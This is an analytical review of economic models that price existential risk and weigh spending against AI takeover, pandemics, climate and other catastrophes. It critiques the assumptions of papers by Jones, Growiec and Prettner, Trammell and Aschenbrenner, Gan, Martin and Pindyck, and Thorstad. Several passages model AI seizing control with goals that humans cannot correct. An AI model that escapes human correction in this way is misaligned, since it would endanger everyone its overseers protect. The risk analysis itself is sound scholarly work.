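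If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even quite risk-averse people would accept a much higher extinction risk, about 25%, because they want to minimise their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI. This reasoning ignores that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Let *W*₀ be total discounted welfare if AI never takes over, and *W*₁ the welfare if it takes over and runs the economy well. If a takeover has a probability *p* of causing immediate extinction, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*W*₁. A planner should accept it only if *p* is below

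*p*\* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

If the economy grows by 30% a year after a takeover and by 1.75% without one, and the discount rate is 3%, the limit is 45% with logarithmic utility (a coefficient of risk aversion of 1). It falls to 0.28% at a coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and to about 0.001% at 2.

The 0.28% figure depends on a questionable assumption about how good life already is. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. At a coefficient of 1.5, people at today's level already have 99.5% of the maximum welfare that consumption could bring. Growth can hardly improve their lives, so they have almost no reason to take risks for it. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption.

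Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same coefficient but choose their other numbers so that a year of life is worth about four times a year's consumption, roughly in line with an empirical estimate. This makes today's consumption about 9 times the level at which life is no better than death. Replacing 47,000 with 9 in Growiec and Prettner's calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 21%, so their conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable is much less secure than it looks.

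To describe how dangerous AI itself might be, Growiec and Prettner divide the path to disaster into steps. AI that can do every job better than humans arrives with probability *p*₁ and takes control with probability *p*₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability *p*₃. If they don't, there is a probability *p*₄ that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. The chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity is then

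*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they choose values that roughly reproduce the overall estimates well-known people have given. For example, values of 70%, 90%, 40% and 60% for the steps give a total of 48%, close to Hinton's 50%. This shows one set of beliefs that could lead to Hinton's figure, but it doesn't test whether the figure is right.

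### How much should society spend?

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. It first compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and a 1% risk of death from AI would be about three times as large. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

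In the model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. After a period of about ten years, humanity dies out with probability *δ*(*x*), which is lower when people spend more. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the welfare from consumption during the period, *V* is the value of life afterwards and *β* is a discount factor. At the best level of spending, the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less equals the welfare gained from a better chance of survival:

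*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*.

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* turns this into

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life ($10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000). The product is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety. He regards his values for effectiveness and the value of life as lower bounds.

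For a more exact answer, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk would remain however much society spent, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to about 0.67%. This is much more than the 1.8% mainly because the assumptions make spending more effective. At that level of spending, *η* is about 0.27 instead of 0.01.

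| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Some concern for future generations | 29.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life, because only their product matters. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the simulations. Leigh's lecture gives "more than 8%" as Jones's baseline, although it is the average across these simulations.

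Jones assumes both the 1% and the range from zero to 2%. He calls 1% a reasonable benchmark for the next two decades and points to the survey of AI researchers, whose medians of 5% or 10% are higher but cover a much longer period.

He notes that the same method could apply to other hazards, such as asteroids. If we spread Ord's estimates evenly over the century, AI has a risk of about 1.05% per decade, close to Jones's figure. Engineered pandemics have a risk of about 0.34% per decade, which would justify spending 4% of GDP a year. Nuclear war, at 0.01%, would justify no spending, and neither would any other risk below about 0.24%. The ranking of the three comes from Ord's estimates. The spending amounts also assume that money is equally effective against each hazard, which is very unlikely. Astronomers have already removed most of the danger from large asteroids at a tiny fraction of these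 costs.

When Jones's model is applied to AI, the other hazards enter it only through the discount factor *β*. Ord's estimates for them would lower *β* by about 0.9% over ten years, which would reduce optimal spending on AI safety from 15.8% to 15.7% of GDP. Jones is right that they barely affect this calculation, but that would be true even if preventing them were an excellent use of money, because the model allows spending only on AI safety.

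Growiec and Prettner arrive at even larger sums. Their planner, with logarithmic utility, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They add that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even if the risk were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates, which is below 0.01%. This is misleading, because their calculation starts at the moment AI takes over. On the values they use to reproduce LeCun's estimate, a takeover has a 0.5% chance of happening, and the risk after it is about 2%. The planner is therefore paying to avoid the 2% risk, which is 200 times as large as LeCun's.

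### Is AI risk orders of magnitude larger than the rest?

Growiec and Prettner leave other hazards out of their main calculations. They explain that a constant background hazard *m* would only raise the discount rate from *ρ* to *ρ* + *m*. If *m* is Stern's 0.1% a year, the largest risk their planner would accept rises from 0.280% to 0.281%.

The background hazard matters more if AI changes it. AI might lower it by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets, but it might also raise it by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. Growiec and Prettner don't know which effect would be larger. They think this matters less than the danger from AI itself, which seems to them "several orders of magnitude" greater than the background hazard.

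They support this by comparing how long humanity could expect to survive. With a constant hazard *m*, the expected lifespan is 1/*m*. They estimate it at a few hundred thousand years or more from natural hazards alone. Nuclear and biological weapons might make it 10 to 100 times shorter, which leaves at least a few thousand years. They say AI without a guarantee of safety would probably reduce it to decades.

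The other estimates they cite don't show such a gap. They quote Ord's total of 16.7%, including about 10 percentage points from AI, and a forecast from the website Metaculus of about 5%, including about 3 from AI. In both cases, the risk from AI is about 1.5 times the risk from everything else combined.

A one-off risk also has to be extremely high to shorten the expected lifespan that much. Suppose humanity's expected lifespan would otherwise be 3,000 years. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately and is harmless afterwards, the expected lifespan is still 2,700 years. It falls to 50 years only if the chance is about 98%. A hazard that stays high for decades could have the same effect, and in one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios the hazard keeps rising as people consume more. But they assume the rate of increase rather than estimate it.

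Their claim is more plausible for a single dangerous year. If most of Ord's 10% risk from AI came in the year that very advanced AI arrived, the risk that year would be a few hundred times his average yearly risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics combined. Over the century, AI would still be only about three times as dangerous as those two together. The claim that AI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous is therefore a judgement, close to those of the most pessimistic experts, and the model provides no evidence for it.

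### Risk that rises and falls with wealth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't single out AI. In slides on their model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI as technologies that may have raised the risk, but the model combines all human-made hazards into one rate. The 2024 version sets it at

*h* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*,

where *k*, *α* and *β* are constants. *A* is the level of technology, which also determines how much people could consume. They actually consume a share *x* of this and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning dangerous production methods. Natural and other unavoidable risks go into the discount rate.

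In the worked example, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, the share they consume, *x*, halves, and the hazard falls to half its original level. A society with better technology can therefore always become safer without becoming poorer.

Whether society gives up consumption for safety depends on how rich it is. Poor people value extra consumption highly, so at first society gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Eventually they give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar rise and fall in models of pollution. In the example, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4%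 a year while consumption still grows by 0.8% a year.

With these numbers, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe. Skipping ahead ten years in technology would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would avoid ten years of danger. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants so that today's hazard would be 0.1% a year, a figure taken from Stern's study of climate policy. They also chose them so that the hazard would start to fall about 25 years from now, but this date is only an illustration.

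Whether the risk eventually falls also depends on assumptions. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer (a coefficient of risk aversion above 1). *β* must also be greater than *α*. Otherwise, technology creates danger at least as fast as society can reduce it by keeping consumption constant, and a catastrophe is inevitable unless consumption falls towards zero.

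*Summary*, a digest of a paper by Thorstad, also objects that consumption drives the risk in the version Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. The 2024 version largely meets this objection, because technology raises the hazard directly. But people in the model still make themselves safer by giving up consumption, and it is unclear whether this would work against every hazard. Paying for pandemic detection fits the model well, but a rich country can't protect itself from nuclear war as easily by spending money if its rivals keep their weapons.

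### When the danger comes from new technology

To represent transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also depend on the speed of technological progress, *Ȧ*:

*h* = *kA*^*α* *Ȧ*^*ζ* *x*^*β*.

If safety policy doesn't change, whether faster technological progress raises or lowers total risk depends on *ζ*, which nobody has measured. Suppose technology moves from one level to another twice as fast. If *ζ* is 1, the yearly hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so the total risk is the same. If *ζ* is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total risk doubles. If *ζ* is 0.5, the total risk falls by about 29%.

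Safety policy makes faster progress more likely to lower risk. Once society has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* is the coefficient of risk aversion. With the values in the worked example, this threshold is 5. Acceleration can lower risk because people are more careful when the hazard is higher, and because one year of sacrifice can protect against several dangerous developments at once. Assuming such shared protection is reasonable for testing wastewater for new diseases, which helps however many laboratories are at work, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that in other plausible models faster progress would probably not lower transition risk.

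In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes their explanation that stopping progress would avoid transition risk but leave humanity exposed to state risk. Some growth is therefore safer than none as long as any state risk exists.

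The commentary goes further and concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. This doesn't follow for a pause on AI alone, because the model covers growth in technology as a whole. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that slowing some technologies while supporting others may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. If AI is mostly a transition risk and also the largest risk, delaying it while vaccines continue to improve could make humanity safer. Determining whether it would requires an estimate of how much of the total risk comes from AI, but the model doesn't separate AI from other risks.

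### Slowing down AI

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause of this kind. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger systems and researching safety. AI creates a state risk for as long as a system exists and a transition risk each time the company builds a stronger one. Slowing down adds to the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, so delay helps only if researchers spend the extra time learning how to make AI safer.

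Gan considers a rule that limits the risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% a month and delays development by at most a year. Without new safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the rule allows. Safety research can halve the danger every 2.9 months at best, so the company needs at least 17 months of it. The company could do this by putting all its computing power into safety first and developing the stronger systems later. Because computing power grows quickly, a company that starts development a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

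The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the risk were 10%, as Ord thinks, and all else were equal, the final system would be only about 4 times as dangerous as the rule allows, and 6 months of safety research could be enough. Gan leaves out all other hazards. By Ord's estimates, a year's delay would add only about 0.09 percentage points of risk from them, which is trivial beside 75%. That addition would matter to someone who accepted the sceptics' median of 0.12% for AI, because it could be nearly as large as the total risk from AI.

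### Leigh's lecture

In his 2026 lecture, Leigh uses one framework for AI and engineered pandemics, in which the probability of extinction rises with dangerous capability and falls with defensive capacity. For AI, capability includes more powerful and independent systems, and defence includes testing and monitoring. For pandemics, capability includes cheap DNA synthesis, and defence includes disease surveillance and quickly adaptable vaccines. In both cases, the risk grows if capability increases much faster than defence.

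Leigh expects this because companies profit from capability, while the benefits of safety go mostly to other people. Each country also hopes that others will pay for protection, and future generations can't pay for it. These reasons explain why society might spend too little on every existential risk, but they don't show which risk is largest. Leigh doesn't measure capability or defence, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure a cheaper gene sequence and a more capable AI on the same scale.

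He ranks the risks using Ord's estimates and concludes that AI and engineered pandemics account for around three-quarters of all catastrophic risk. But those estimates cover only existential catastrophes. Nuclear war has a much larger share in the superforecasters' forecasts of events that kill a tenth of humanity.

### Where the models get their probabilities

Clancy's model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* fits the usual pattern, with engineered pathogens as the hazard he studies in detail. Gan doesn't fit it exactly, because he leaves out the other hazards, and neither do Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who combine all human-made hazards into a rate that changes over time. None of these economists calculates from the model which hazards are more likely. Even models with several separate catastrophes take the probability of each as an input.

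| Model | Hazard studied | Source of its probability | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | Climate damage | Assumption of 0.1% a year for extinction | Part of the discount rate |
| Jones, growth | AI | None; he calculates the acceptable risk | Ordinary deaths, which AI may reduce |
| Jones, spending | AI | Benchmark of 1%, with a survey for comparison | Part of the discount factor |
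| *The Economics of p(doom)* | AI takeover | Values chosen to match well-known people's estimates | Constant added to the discount rate |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | All human-made hazards together | Stern's 0.1% a year | Unavoidable risks, in the discount rate |
| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Engineered pathogens | The 2022 tournament | Part of a constant yearly chance that the present period ends |
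| Gan | Loss of control over AI | The AI Futures Project's worked example | Left out |
| Leigh's lecture (Australian Treasury) | AI and engineered pandemics | Ord | Mentioned but not modelled |

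## Should the largest risk get the most money?

Most of these models calculate how much to spend on a single hazard, and we can't just add up those amounts when several hazards need money. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, would give up most of people's consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction from AI, which would leave little to spend on any other hazard. To divide money between hazards, we need to know how spending on one changes the value of spending on the others.

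### Two catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models several catastrophes together. Humanity survives all of them, but each one makes people permanently poorer.

Their simplest example has two dates, today and some later year. Two catastrophes are certain to strike by the later year unless people avert them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 unit today, and later it will be 1 unit if people avert both catastrophes, a half if they avert one, and a quarter if they avert neither. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, the welfare from consuming *C* is −1/*C*, and total welfare is the sum for the two dates. The last column of the table assumes that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption at both dates.

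| Catastrophes averted | Later consumption, before costs | Welfare, before costs | Welfare, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.5 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Giving up a share *w* of consumption at both dates divides welfare by 1 − *w*. People would therefore pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert one of the two catastrophes, because −3/0.6 is −5, the same welfare as doing nothing. They would pay up to 60% to avert both. If they faced only one catastrophe, they would pay up to 33% to avert it.

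The threat of a second catastrophe raises the amount people would pay to avert the first from 33% to 40%, because people who expect to be poor value each remaining unit of consumption more. The amount rises whenever the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1. But people would pay only 60% to avert both, less than the 80% total of the two separate amounts, because giving up consumption also hurts more when they have already given some up.

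Each project costs 35% of consumption and is worth 40%, so both pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet people do best by averting just one catastrophe, because averting the other is then worth only a third of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

In the full model, catastrophes strike at random and can strike repeatedly. Let *wᵢ* be the share of consumption that people would pay to avert catastrophe *i*, *τᵢ* the share that averting it actually costs, and *γ* the coefficient of risk aversion. Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into units of welfare:

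*Bᵢ* = (1 − *wᵢ*)^(1−*γ*) − 1 and *Kᵢ* = (1 − *τᵢ*)^(1−*γ*) − 1.

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *Bᵢ*) / (the product of the (1 + *Kᵢ*)).

Benefits add, but costs multiply, so each extra project has to clear a higher bar than the one before.

One of their examples has a large catastrophe and two smaller ones, with a risk aversion of 2. People would pay 50% of consumption to avert the large one, and averting it would cost 33%. They would pay 37.5% to avert each smaller one, and averting it would cost 20%. In welfare units, *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5 for the large catastrophe, and *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each smaller one.

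| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 1.41 |

The best choice is to avert both smaller catastrophes and leave the large one alone, even though society should choose the large one if it could avert only one. Starting with the large one and then looking for further improvements gives a worse score, 1.39.

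Ranking the projects by benefit relative to cost would have given the right answer here, but that doesn't always work either. In another example, one catastrophe has a *B* of 8 and a *K* of 0.4, a ratio of 20, while a much larger one has a *B* of 36 and a *K* of 4, a ratio of 9. Averting only the larger one is best, despite its lower ratio. There is no general shortcut, so with *N* catastrophes a planner may have to compare all 2^*N* combinations.

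Some of this strangeness comes from treating each project as all or nothing. Martin and Pindyck also consider projects that can be scaled down, where cutting a catastrophe's probability by a fraction *p* costs 1 − (1 − *τ*)^*p* of consumption. In the example with three catastrophes, the best plan is then to avert both smaller ones and cut the probability of the large one by about 27%. That cut would cost about 10% of consumption, compared with 20% for averting each of the smaller ones, so the largest risk would still get the least money.

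The effect is strong here because the costs are enormous. The ordinary rule, to fund whatever is worth more than it costs, works well for a few cheap projects but also fails when there are many. Suppose people would pay 2% of consumption to avert each of a long list of small catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5%. They should avert 17 at a risk aversion of 2, but only 6 at a risk aversion of 4.

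### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real threats. The table gives their estimates and the average loss, which is calculated from their assumptions about how severe each event would be. The table in their paper lists a cost of 3% for floods, but their other figures fit 2%.

| Catastrophe | Expected events per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay (*γ* = 2) | Willingness to pay (*γ* = 4) |
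|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Every project is worth more than it costs, but society shouldn't fund all seven. At a risk aversion of 2, it should leave out climate and earthquakes. At 4, it should fund climate but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Climate is funded at the higher value because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and more risk-averse people give more weight to severe losses. Storms are only narrowly excluded at 4, so a small change in the inputs would get them funded again.

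Pandemics are the largest risk by willingness to pay, and society should avert them in both cases. But they don't get the most money, because averting them costs 2% of consumption, compared with 3% for nuclear terrorism and 4% for climate.

The inputs vary a lot in quality. Those for floods, storms and earthquakes come from a dataset of 2,597 disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008. The rate for nuclear terrorism is roughly the average of two opinions, one of which gave a 50% chance of an attack on the United States within ten years of 2004, though none occurred. For bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck assume the same rate and cost as for nuclear terrorism. For pandemics, they assume an average death rate of 3.5%, treat it as equivalent to a 17.5% loss of consumption, and offer the 2% cost as a best guess. The climate cost is double an estimate of the cost of complying with the Kyoto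 Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions.

They call these numbers rough and mean them mostly as an illustration. The list also omits nuclear war and AI, so we can't use it to decide how to divide money among the hazards that forecasters consider most likely to cause extinction.

### Counting deaths

A pandemic mostly kills people rather than making the survivors poorer, so Martin and Pindyck (2020) add deaths to the model in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. They use the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small cuts in risk. They set it at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, an event that kills 5% of people is then as bad as one that cuts everybody's consumption by 26%.

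By one estimate, society would pay about 10% of consumption every year to avoid pandemics like the 1918 influenza, if one starts every 50 years on average. About 40% of that amount is due to the background threat of severe recessions. The figure is 18% if pandemics are twice as frequent and recessions are more frequent but smaller.

These amounts depend heavily on the value of a statistical life. Economists measure that value from small risks, and it may not apply to mass death. At the value Martin and Pindyck use, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Even if a life were valued at only two or three times a person's lifetime consumption, society would pay 4% to 9% to avoid pandemics. Martin and Pindyck cite studies suggesting that society could greatly reduce the risk for much less.

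The rule about adding benefits and multiplying costs also fails when deaths are counted, because a deadly catastrophe kills some people instead of making everybody poorer. A planner therefore has to calculate total welfare separately for each combination of projects.

### Why extinction is different

The presence of other dangers makes it more valuable to avert a catastrophe that people would survive, but less valuable to avert extinction from any one cause, because the people saved may die of another.

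The table illustrates this by comparing the two-date example with an extinction version, which replaces each catastrophe with an independent 50% chance that everybody dies before the later date. For the extinction version, it shows how many percentage points each action adds to the chance of survival.

| Action | Catastrophe that halves consumption: willingness to pay | Extinction risk of 50%: gain in survival |
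|---|---|---|
| Remove the only threat | 33% | 50 points |
| Remove one of two threats | 40% | 25 points |
| Then remove the other | 33% of what remains | 50 points |
| Remove both | 60% | 75 points |

If two independent risks each have a 50% chance of causing extinction, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. Removing either risk therefore makes removing the other more valuable.

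This can reverse the advice. Suppose removing either extinction risk costs as much as people would pay to raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points. Removing one isn't worthwhile, because it raises the chance by only 25 points, but removing both raises it by 75 points for the price of 60. People should therefore remove both risks or neither, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's example they should avert one catastrophe but not both.

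Health economists have studied the same effect in individuals. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that programmes against a single disease, such as measles vaccination, can also reduce deaths from other causes, because people who no longer expect to die of measles have more reason to protect themselves against other risks. Evaluations that count only the target disease may therefore underestimate a programme's benefits. An earlier paper, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, looks for such effects in data on tetanus vaccination for newborns.

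In another version, Dow, Philipson and colleagues argue in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that people should focus on the most immediate cause of death. If cancer would kill a man at 60 and heart disease at 80, preventing only the heart disease gains him nothing. He should work on delaying the cancer until it, too, would kill him at 80. This argument supports reducing the largest risk first, but only until it is no larger than the next one.

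The economist Fwu-Ranq Chang later showed that, under some conditions, spending on one kind of prevention replaces spending on another instead of supporting it. That seems likely when money is short, because a dollar spent on one project can't be spent on the other, even if each makes the other more useful.

Over a single century, existential risks interact only weakly unless they are very high. On Ord's figures, eliminating AI risk would reduce total risk by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 10 if there were no other hazards. The argument for equalising risks is also weak, because nobody knows which hazard would strike first, and preventing any one of them might save humanity. Over many centuries, however, the other risks add up.

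### High risk and a short future

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this to challenge people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

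Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a tenth and leaves later risks unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving this century rises by 2 percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries, including the present one, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. The effects cancel exactly because a risk ten times higher makes the reduction ten times larger but the value of surviving ten times smaller.

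Cutting one century's risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk per century is high. The cut is worth a twentieth of a century at 20% risk and half a century at 2%. Even permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only about 0.56 centuries.

Thorstad finds that reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, but still worth less when risk is high. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when that risk is 20%, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%.

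The usual reply is that humanity is in a time of perils, so the risk is high now but will soon fall. If it stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fv*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) *V*ₛ,

where *V*ₛ is the value of the safe future, calculated with the earlier formula at the lower risk. The table from *High risk, low reward*, slightly shortened here, gives the value in centuries of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

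| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply works if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect both. Ord and others hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity between countries would help, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so acting for everyone would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to them. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but less clearly against a hostile AI. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could steer one towards it.

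He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting one institution in charge of managing the other risks. This is a large omission, because AI is the largest risk on Ord's list. If AI is a transition risk, its danger should fall once humanity gets through the transition. But on Ord's figures, the other hazards add up to a risk of about 8.7% a century, and if that never fell, the future after a safe transition would be worth only about 10 centuries. The future would be astronomically valuable only if something also reduced the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies.

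Even if Thorstad is right, his argument has little effect on which extinction risk should be reduced first, because a shorter future lowers the value of preventing extinction from AI and from pandemics by about the same proportion. The argument matters more for deciding how much to spend on extinction risks in total and how much on problems that harm people alive today.

### When the expected loss is infinite

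All these comparisons assume that we can calculate an expected loss. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this assumption can fail for climate change. We have little data on extreme warming, so even a careful estimate leaves a substantial chance of outcomes far worse than anything on record. The distribution of losses has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Economists usually assume that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that, under these conditions, the expected loss can be infinite.

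Martin and Pindyck use a distribution in which *z*, the fraction of consumption left after a catastrophe, is below any level *x* with probability *x*^*β*, so a lower *β* means a fatter tail. At a risk aversion of 4, the average damage to welfare depends on the average of 1/*z*³, which is *β*/(*β* − 3).

| *β* | Average loss of consumption | Average of 1/*z*³ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 3.1 | 24% | 31 |
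| 3.01 | 25% | 301 |
| 3 | 25% | Infinite |

The climate catastrophe in Martin and Pindyck's table has a *β* of 4. A slightly fatter tail barely changes the average loss of consumption, but makes the expected loss of welfare infinite. Data on climate disasters could not distinguish a *β* of 3.01 from one of 3. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by assuming that *β* is always high enough to keep the expected welfare loss finite.

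If two hazards both have infinite expected losses, we can't rank them. We can't even say that halving the probability of one is an improvement, because half of infinity is still infinite. Taken literally, the theorem would justify spending almost everything on climate change, but it would justify the same for every other hazard with a similar tail, which is a good reason not to use it to set budgets.

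One solution is to limit the loss by setting a floor on consumption. People accept small risks of death for modest sums, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. But the choice of floor can determine the answer. With a *β* of 2, the average of 1/*z*³ is 28 if the floor is 10% of normal consumption, 298 if it is 1%, and 2,998 if it is 0.1%.

Extinction creates a similar difficulty because we have to choose a value for everything that would be lost. Counting 10^16 future lives instead of the 8 billion people alive now makes the loss more than a million times larger. That choice can determine whether an unlikely extinction risk matters more than a likely war with many survivors.

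### Small risks that are cheap to cut

Even if we knew the exact size of each risk, we would still need to know how much another dollar would reduce it. In an invented example, a large risk has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century and a small one has a 1% chance. The table shows how many percentage points each successive $10 billion would remove from each risk. Both sets of figures fall because the cheapest and most effective measures come first.

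| Spending on that risk | Large risk | Small risk |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second $10 billion | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Third $10 billion | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fourth $10 billion | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With $20 billion, the best plan is to spend everything on the small risk, even though the other is ten times as large. With $40 billion, the best plan is to split the money equally, which removes 0.51 points in total, compared with 0.34 if all of it went to the large risk. With $60 billion, the large risk should get $40 billion. The best split therefore depends on the budget as well as the risks, and neglected problems often deserve priority because nobody has yet paid for the cheapest measures.

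The size of a risk still matters, because the same proportional cut is worth more when the risk is larger. Jones's spending formula multiplies a risk's size by the effectiveness of spending on it. For Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme, changing only the estimate of the risk moved the cost of saving a life-year from 13 cents to $1,600. But forecasters have put far more effort into estimating the size of risks than how much spending would reduce them, so funders often have only a ranking by size.

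### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending

A government may not need a precise ranking of risks to see that it spends too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend much more even if it gives no weight to future generations. They use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution.

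They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the tournament's 10% of the population. They take their estimates for the next century from Ord, with a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. These give a combined risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

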